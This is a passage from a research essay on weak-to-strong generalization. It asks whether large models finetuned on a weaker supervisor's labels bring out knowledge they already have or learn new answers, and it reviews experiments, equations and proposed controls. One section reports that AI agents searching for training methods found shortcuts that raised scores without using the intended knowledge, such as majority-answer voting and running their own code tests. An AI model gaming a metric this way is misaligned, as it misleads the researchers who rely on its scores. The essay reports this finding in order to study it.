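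A calculation for an idealised student shows how this could work. Suppose it is deciding whether the labels have their usual meaning or the opposite, and assumes that each label follows the true rule with probability *q*. After *r* labels that fit the usual meaning and *f* that fit the opposite, the odds in favour of the usual meaning are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{r-f}$$

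If the old odds are 1,000 to 1 and *q* is 0.9, each flipped label divides the odds by 9, so four in a row are enough to make the opposite meaning more likely. But if a weak supervisor gets seven labels right and three wrong, *r* − *f* is 4, and the odds in favour of the usual meaning rise to more than six million to 1. The same reasoning leads the student to accept consistent flipping and to reject occasional errors.

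The student could also learn the supervisor's own rule, mistakes included, which fits every label. Each mistake in the labels multiplies the odds of this rule over the correct one by 9, or about 3.2 bits of evidence. The number of mistakes needed to favor the supervisor's rule depends on how complicated its errors are. If one sentence of 440 bits describes them all, as with errors on the longest questions, about 140 mistakes are enough, and a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time makes that many in about 460 labels. If the errors take 10,000 bits to describe, the student needs about 10,500 labels. Real students don't do this calculation, but they did start copying errors on the longest questions much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors.

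On this account, a large student resists its supervisor's errors only until it has trained on enough weak labels. Burns and colleagues expect naive finetuning on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large distillation experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student had much more capacity than its teacher. A student's size and the number of weak labels therefore need to be considered together, since a student that looks independent after a few thousand labels may look like an imitator after a few million.

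Differences between prompting and finetuning also explain some of the conflict. A small model may ignore 32 flipped labels in a prompt because it is bad at learning from prompts, not because it is resistant to wrong labels. Finetuning repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to fit thousands of labels, and small students trained this way copied more errors than large ones did. Prompting results are therefore a poor guide to what small students learn in finetuning.

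Wei and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models have both stronger expectations about what labels mean and more ability to override them. Their results for instruction tuning support the idea that the two can vary separately. The instruction-tuned PaLM models were better than the originals at learning that "foo" and "bar" stood for two classes, but worse at following flipped labels. But this explanation fits almost any result. If a large model follows the labels, we can say its ability to override was stronger, and if it doesn't, we can say its expectations were. The explanation based on simple and complicated errors is more definite. It predicts that larger students should still copy errors that follow an obvious rule.

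### Open models

Several experiments with open models show that the ratio of student size to supervisor size doesn't determine how much of the gap a student recovers. Shi and colleagues taught maths to two students, each with about nine times as many parameters as its supervisor. Before any filtering, the Llama student recovered 7% of the gap on GSM8K and 36% on MATH, while the DeepSeek student recovered 51% and 66%. The Llama supervisor was already quite good at GSM8K, which left a gap of less than six points.

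*EnsemW2S* (2025) describes tests of many pairs of Pythia models, using a method that combines several weak models into a better supervisor. The method helped consistently except where the models were too small to learn anything meaningful about the task. Better weak labels evidently don't help models below a minimum level of ability.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose a more precise measure of distance than size. Like Li and Cai, they treat finetuning as learning a linear rule on fixed features. Their formula estimates how far a student trained on weak labels falls short of the same model trained on correct ones:

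$$\text{shortfall} \approx \lVert P_s (I - P_w)\, y \rVert^2$$

Here *y* is the list of correct labels, scaled for the number of examples. *P_w* keeps the part of *y* that the supervisor's main features can express, so *(I − P_w)y* is the part the supervisor misses. *P_s* keeps the part of this error that the student's main features could have expressed, and the student inherits that part.

In one of their examples, the supervisor's only useful feature is a noisy version of the true answer, and its predictions have an average squared error of 0.4. The student's main feature is the true answer itself. After training on the weak labels, the student matches them almost perfectly, including the noise, but its error on new examples is only 0.16. This is because it memorises the noise using minor features that have almost no effect on new examples. The remaining error comes from the supervisor's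 tendency to understate the answer. This helps explain why extra capacity need not make a large student worse, since a student can memorise wrong labels without learning to make similar mistakes on new examples.

The theory doesn't imply that larger students always inherit less, because a student with richer features may be able to express more of its supervisor's errors. The result depends on which features it has. Xue and colleagues tested their measure, which doesn't need correct labels, by finetuning the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from 28 smaller language models. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error. In a separate experiment on predicting the properties of molecules, it was also a finer guide than the supervisor's size. Each experiment used the same student throughout, so these results are about distance and can't show what happens when the student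 grows.

### Small, middling and very large students

For small students, the label-learning reading fits better, though only moderately well. These students do poorly with prompts, gain more from thousands of labels and copy a larger share of their supervisor's mistakes. But they would have made some of those mistakes anyway, and they often outperform their supervisors, which copying alone can't explain. "Small" is best understood as having little existing skill at the task, since a recent model with a few billion parameters may be more capable than a much larger one from 2020.

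Medium-sized students probably learn in both ways. They know enough for weak labels to bring out some ability, but a few examples in a prompt don't fully replace finetuning, so the labels seem to do more than identify the task. This is the least certain of the three cases because the published trends are smooth curves with no obvious point where one kind of learning takes over from the other.

For very large students, there is fairly strong evidence that elicitation is the better explanation on familiar language tasks. A prompt with five weak labels can match naive finetuning, and these students copy the fewest errors. This doesn't hold for chess, where some large students lost skill, or for reward modelling, where PGR stayed low at every size. The largest student in these experiments was GPT-4, and extending the trend to newer, more capable models would be risky. A model that can easily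 predict its supervisor's mistakes might copy more of them than GPT-4 did.

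## Which experiments can separate elicitation from learning?

A student that outperforms its weak supervisor may have already known the answers, or it may have learned them from the labels. Even a student that knew nothing about the subject could average out scattered errors and make fewer mistakes than the labels, so PGR could be high in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires a control, a second training run that changes one thing and should give different results depending on which explanation is right.

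### Training without a supervisor

The simplest control is to remove the weak supervisor and have the student produce its own labels. If weak supervision works by elicitation, the student should do about as well as before, provided it can tell what the task is. If the student instead learns answers from the weak labels, it should do worse without them.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, who trained models on preferences without human labels, used the same method on questions with definite answers. The method starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a question, shows the base model the other questions with their current labels, and takes the model's most probable answer as the new label. After fixing any contradictions, it keeps the new label if this raises the score of the whole set:

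$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I$$

Here *p* is the base model's probability for label *y_i* on question *x_i*, *I* is the number of contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct would count as a contradiction. The search sometimes accepts a lower score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. The table shows the accuracy of Llama base models with labels from three sources.

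| Task | Correct labels | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The blog task resembles weak-to-strong training with people as the weak supervisors. Human annotators were right on only 60% of the test pairs, and prompting the model with human labels brought out much less of its ability than prompting it with its own labels.

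The researchers also tested whether the model simply tolerated errors. They randomly flipped correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels, then put each set in long prompts. The model's own labels always gave substantially better results. Its mistakes, unlike the random ones, probably fit a concept it already had. This is good evidence for elicitation because the model's own labels contain no outside answers.

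However, the TruthfulQA result isn't fully label-free. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the method's contradiction rule depended on the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise, so identifying one obviously false answer could determine the labels of the others. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. On the Alpaca preferences, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

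Their own, simpler methods still support the main finding. In the best one, the model labels some questions, those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and a rule removes contradictions. Repeated finetuning on these labels recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one finetuned on correct labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such results by treating the pretrained model as the source of the missing supervision, since pretraining has already made some sets of labels much more plausible than others.

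A label-free method can also fail. Wen, Ankner and colleagues' method couldn't find a made-up preference for poems that mention "sun". The researchers also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels and used it to train a production assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. They suspect that the human labels were better in those two areas.

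### Starting from random labels

Randomly labelled examples are a useful control because they can show a model what the task is but not which answers are right. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a prompt with two such examples recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Most of the benefit of the longer prompt therefore did not depend on its labels being correct.

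*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using random labels to start a loop. The model labels a training set with randomly labelled examples in its prompt. The answers it is most confident about become the examples for the next round, and the process repeats for several rounds. For maths problems, the first examples are worked solutions with the steps out of order. The model then generates ten solutions to each problem, and its confidence in an answer is measured by how many of them reach it.

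| Task | Model | No examples | Random or invalid examples | Correct examples | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classification tasks | Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 43.8 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| 17 classification tasks | Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 45.9 | 60.5 | 60.1 |
| Two tasks with 28 and 77 classes | Llama-3-8B | 21.4 | 2.5 | 29.1 | 33.4 |
| Two tasks with 28 and 77 classes | Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 2.3 | 26.4 | 32.7 |
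| Two sets of maths problems | Llama-3-8B | 53.5 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| Two sets of maths problems | Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 35.4 | 53.4 | 49.0 |

The classification scores are for prompts with 16 examples and use macro-F1, an average over classes in which 100 is perfect. The maths scores are percentages of correct answers. The model's weights never changed in these tests, so the model must already have been able to reach the final scores. Where the loop beat correct examples, the reason may be its choice of examples rather than better labels. It chose examples that the model found clear, while the researchers picked the correctly labelled classification examples without regard to clarity.

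The loop can start from examples with wrong solutions, but those solutions need to be relevant to their problems. In one test on GSM8K, the initial solutions had nothing to do with the problems they were paired with. Llama-3-8B solved 3.9% of the test problems with these examples and 2.8% after four rounds, although it could solve 44.3% with no examples. Other kinds of faulty solution, including some with invalid reasoning, led to an accuracy of about 50% or more.

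### When labels have to choose between concepts

Most of these datasets have one obvious concept for a model to find. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests a case with two, using claims from a fact-checking site that differ in both truth and political leaning. Every method's labels matched leaning better than truth when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method's labels still did when the prompt asked about truth.

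In a test on GSM8K solutions, an added character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by over 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution had a smaller effect, usually lowering accuracy by under 5 points. The models were probably following whichever feature was most salient.

A label-free method can therefore fail even when the student has already learned the answers, because the method doesn't specify which concept the researchers want. Weak labels could then help a great deal just by identifying that concept. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training, so it is unknown whether weak labels would have fixed these failures.

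The amount of training data also affects the result. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased this to about 30,000 for GSM8K and Alpaca, finetuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, while the label-free methods gained less, stayed level or collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think the model learned something new in the larger runs. That is plausible, but extra correct labels might also bring out existing ability that 2,000 examples did not, and a model that trains on its own answers can reinforce its mistakes.

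If they are right, a strong ceiling trained on many thousands of correct labels reflects some new learning. That would lower the PGR of even a perfectly elicited student, as house rules can.

### The same student with and without weak labels

Wen, Qiu and colleagues first tuned methods by hand, including training on weak labels and label-free elicitation with the same student. Both did poorly on chat preferences, which could be because the student lacked the knowledge or because the methods failed to bring it out. Their AI agents then found methods that reached a much higher PGR with the same student. This suggests that the hand-tuned methods were the main problem, though repeated test scores may have helped the agents.

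One method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training. It worked on maths but failed on code, where those answers were much worse. We would expect this if the method elicits existing ability, though this is only one method on two tasks.

The agents also found ways to score well without using the student's or the supervisor's knowledge. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they wrote tests and ran the programs. A control has to exclude such shortcuts, because otherwise a high PGR may reflect neither elicitation nor learning.

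### A few correct labels or many weak ones

Correct labels can identify the concept a student should use without passing on a supervisor's mistakes. If labels only identify the task, a few dozen correct ones should work about as well as thousands of weak ones. If the student also learns answers, its accuracy should keep rising with more labels.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared weak and correct labels by giving them hypothetical prices of ten cents and one dollar each. The supervisor had half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3 8B. The student trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones, in whatever mix worked best for the budget. The table shows averages over three yes-or-no datasets.

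| Budget | Correct labels it could buy | Weak labels it could buy | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 17 | 170 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 65 | 650 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 257 | 2,570 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 1,025 | 10,250 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 4,097 | 40,970 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, and buying only correct ones worked best on a large budget. In between, the student did best with many weak labels followed by some correct ones. At $257, a 90% share of weak labels means roughly 1,200 weak and 130 correct. Better weak labels made this middle range less pronounced, because weak labels alone then worked better.

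Accuracy was still rising with thousands of correct labels, which doesn't fit a strict elicitation reading. On that reading, it should have levelled off early, as it does when examples teach only a format. But the student had a new output layer with random starting weights, and it needed some labels to connect its existing knowledge to that layer. Adding two weakly labelled examples to every prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65, but only from 87% to 88% at $4,097. So part of the early rise came from making the task clearer.

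Mallen and Belrose also varied label quality separately in the prompt and in finetuning. Label quality hardly mattered in the prompt but had a large effect in finetuning. The same student could thus use prompt labels mainly to identify the task, while still being sensitive to whether its training labels were correct.

They argue that finetuning in these tasks is still best understood as elicitation. After a few dozen or a few hundred examples, their models answered unrelated questions better than chance. A label for one question can't contain the answer to an unrelated one, so pretraining must already have given the models something close to a general ability to judge answers. This is strong evidence that elicitation explains the accuracy a student reaches with a few hundred labels. It is weaker evidence for the rise from 77% to 87%, which took thousands of labels and could include learning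 subtler rules about what counts as correct in each dataset.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with 10 examples, the fewest OpenAI's finetuning service allowed. But GPT-4o-mini was already an assistant and kept its existing output layer, so size may not explain its result.

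### Looking inside the student

A student may have internal knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers. Researchers can look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from a frozen model's internal activations. The probe can only weight and add up those activations, so if it succeeds, the model must already represent the answer in a fairly direct form.

Burns and colleagues trained probes on the strong model's final activations, always using correct labels, and averaged the results over some of their language datasets.

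| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then the probe | 78% |
| Finetuning the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Finetuning on weak labels closed 6 points of the 10-point gap between the probe on the base model and full finetuning on correct labels, so the correct answers became easier to predict from the student's representations. If the student had only learned to imitate its supervisor, its representations should have become better at predicting the supervisor's answers but no better at predicting the correct ones.

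The probe also did noticeably better than the student's own answers after naive finetuning, so the student represented more of the truth than its answers showed. Both readings could be right about the same student, because weak labels could make the correct concept more salient inside the model and also teach its output layer some of the supervisor's mistakes.

But the student may not have had all of this knowledge beforehand. Most weak labels are correct, so finetuning on them could also have built a new representation of the right answers. Probing for the supervisor's mistakes before and after finetuning would show whether they also became easier to predict. It would also help to probe the student after finetuning on random labels, which could make the task clearer but couldn't teach any answers.

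### A student that had never seen a label

Language models may have read questions and answers very similar to the test during pretraining. Burns and colleagues' image experiment, in which AlexNet supervised two DINO models, avoids this problem because the DINO models had never seen a category label. The researchers froze each DINO model, trained a linear classifier on its features using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet images, and tested the classifier on another 10,000.

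| Student | AlexNet | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so the effect doesn't depend on a student having seen the labelled task in pretraining. Their visual features were frozen during this training, so each must already have represented beagles as similar to each other and different from buses.

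But the student also had to learn which category number meant "beagle", because DINO models don't contain that information and only AlexNet's labels could supply it. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 40,000 images come to about 40 per category. If AlexNet labels about 23 of 40 beagles correctly and labels the other 17 as several different breeds, "beagle" is still the most common label among images that the student represents similarly. The student can then apply that label to beagles that AlexNet gets wrong.

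We could call this elicitation, since the student already had the groups and the labels only named them. But the student had to learn 1,000 names from the labels, which is much more information than it would need to identify one task. Where AlexNet regularly confuses two breeds, the student may also learn the wrong name for a whole group, which could explain some of the 10.7-point gap between the stronger student and its ceiling.

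### What the 2026 theories prove

Two mathematical papers from 2026 analyse how pretraining could make weak labels enough. In Awano and Suzuki's paper, pretraining narrows the student's search to a small subspace. Their simulation used a 128-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space, and many of the student's neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps. Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its features for other tasks if the number of neurons for each task meets certain conditions.

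The proof requires strong assumptions. The reward must be a sum of separate tasks, nearly all training inputs must lie in the right subspace, and the weak model's neurons must already point almost exactly in the target direction. The algorithm also transforms the weak model's output before training on it, whereas naive finetuning uses the labels as they are.

The theorem doesn't prove that the student becomes more accurate than the weak model on the target task, because the weak model's error limits the guarantee. When Awano and Suzuki write that the student surpasses the weak model, they mean that it learns the target direction and keeps abilities the weak model never had. Ordinary finetuning on correct labels did much worse in their simulation, but it also used inputs from the whole space, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether weak labels are better than correct ones.

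Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat pretraining as finding the direction in which the data varies most. If this is close enough to the target direction, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth despite the supervisor's bias. In simplified form, their limit on the student's squared distance from the target is

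$$\text{error after } T \text{ steps} \leq r^T D_0 + (1-r^T)\left(N + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

*D₀* is the largest possible starting error in that region, and *r* is slightly less than 1, so the first term shrinks as training goes on. *N* comes from random noise in training, *φ* is the supervisor's bias, and *μ* is the strength of the pull towards the truth. The student's error falls at first, then levels off at a value that depends on the supervisor. A student that starts from a random point learns essentially nothing about a sufficiently hard concept, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

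This shows why pretraining may be necessary, but it assumes much of the elicitation reading. For three example networks, the guaranteed region extended only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target, so the guarantee covers only a student that is already almost correct before finetuning. In simulations, starting as far as about 50 degrees away could be enough. The formula also doesn't compare the student with its supervisor, and a fairly good supervisor might already be below the limit. With long training, the simulated student's error rose back towards the supervisor's.

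Yao, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 154 saved checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, with 1-billion-parameter models as supervisors. On two preference datasets, students from early checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors, while students from later ones did and then levelled off. This supports the claim that pretraining matters, but it doesn't separate elicitation from learning, because a model with little pretraining may have few existing answers to elicit and also be bad at learning new ones.

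They also report that weak-to-strong accuracy correlated strongly with the accuracy of a linear probe on the same checkpoint, with an *r*² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This isn't surprising, because their students were also linear classifiers on a frozen model. Both measurements depended on how well a linear classifier could predict the labels from the same representation.

### One experiment with all the controls

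A more decisive experiment would use the same student, supervisor and questions for every control. OLMo would be a suitable student because its developers have published its pretraining text and many checkpoints, so researchers could check what it was trained on. The task could be judging answers to science questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The researchers would first teach the supervisor two extra rules. One would be invented, such as "every mineral from the island of Torvane conducts electricity", so no student could know it from pretraining. It would count as correct in the test. The other would be false and contradict something the student knows, such as "every snake is venomous". The researchers would then ask the student new questions about other minerals and snakes to see whether it had learned either rule or only memorised particular labels. This would test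 directly for the complementary knowledge that researchers could only infer from earlier experiments.

The researchers would then train separate copies of the student on different labels for the same questions and compare their scores on new ones.

| Training labels | Prediction if labels only elicit | Prediction if the student also learns answers |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own, with 16 correct labels to identify the task | Same score as weak labels on ordinary questions | Lower score than weak labels |
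| 16, 256 and 4,096 correct labels | Accuracy levels off early | Accuracy keeps rising |
| Weak labels | Chance on the minerals, few errors on the snakes | Learns both rules |
| Labels as accurate as the weak ones, with random errors | Same score as weak labels | Higher score than weak labels |

The 16 correct labels would have to exclude minerals and snakes. Two copies trained on separate halves of the correct labels would show how much answers change from one run to another, so that the researchers wouldn't mistake this variation for knowledge from the supervisor. They would also test a prompt with the same 16 labels and no finetuning. If *a₀* is the accuracy with that prompt, the share of the gain that the student can reproduce without a supervisor is

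$$\frac{a_{\text{own labels}} - a_0}{a_{\text{weak labels}} - a_0}$$

Suppose the student scores 60% on ordinary questions with the prompt, 72% after training on its own labels and 75% after training on weak labels. Its own labels would then produce 12 of the 15 points gained, or 80%, which would suggest that most of the gain comes from elicitation. But two students with similar scores can answer different questions correctly, so the researchers would also compare their answers question by question.

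Finally, they would train linear probes for the correct answers and for the supervisor's answers before and after each run. The snake questions would be especially useful. If the student began to call harmless snakes venomous while a probe could still recover the correct answers from its activations, the weak labels would have changed its answers without erasing its knowledge. If the probe also failed, finetuning would have damaged that knowledge or at least made it harder to recover. Repeating all the runs on an early, a middle and a late OLMo checkpoint would show whether the student relies less on its supervisor as pretraining adds to its knowledge.
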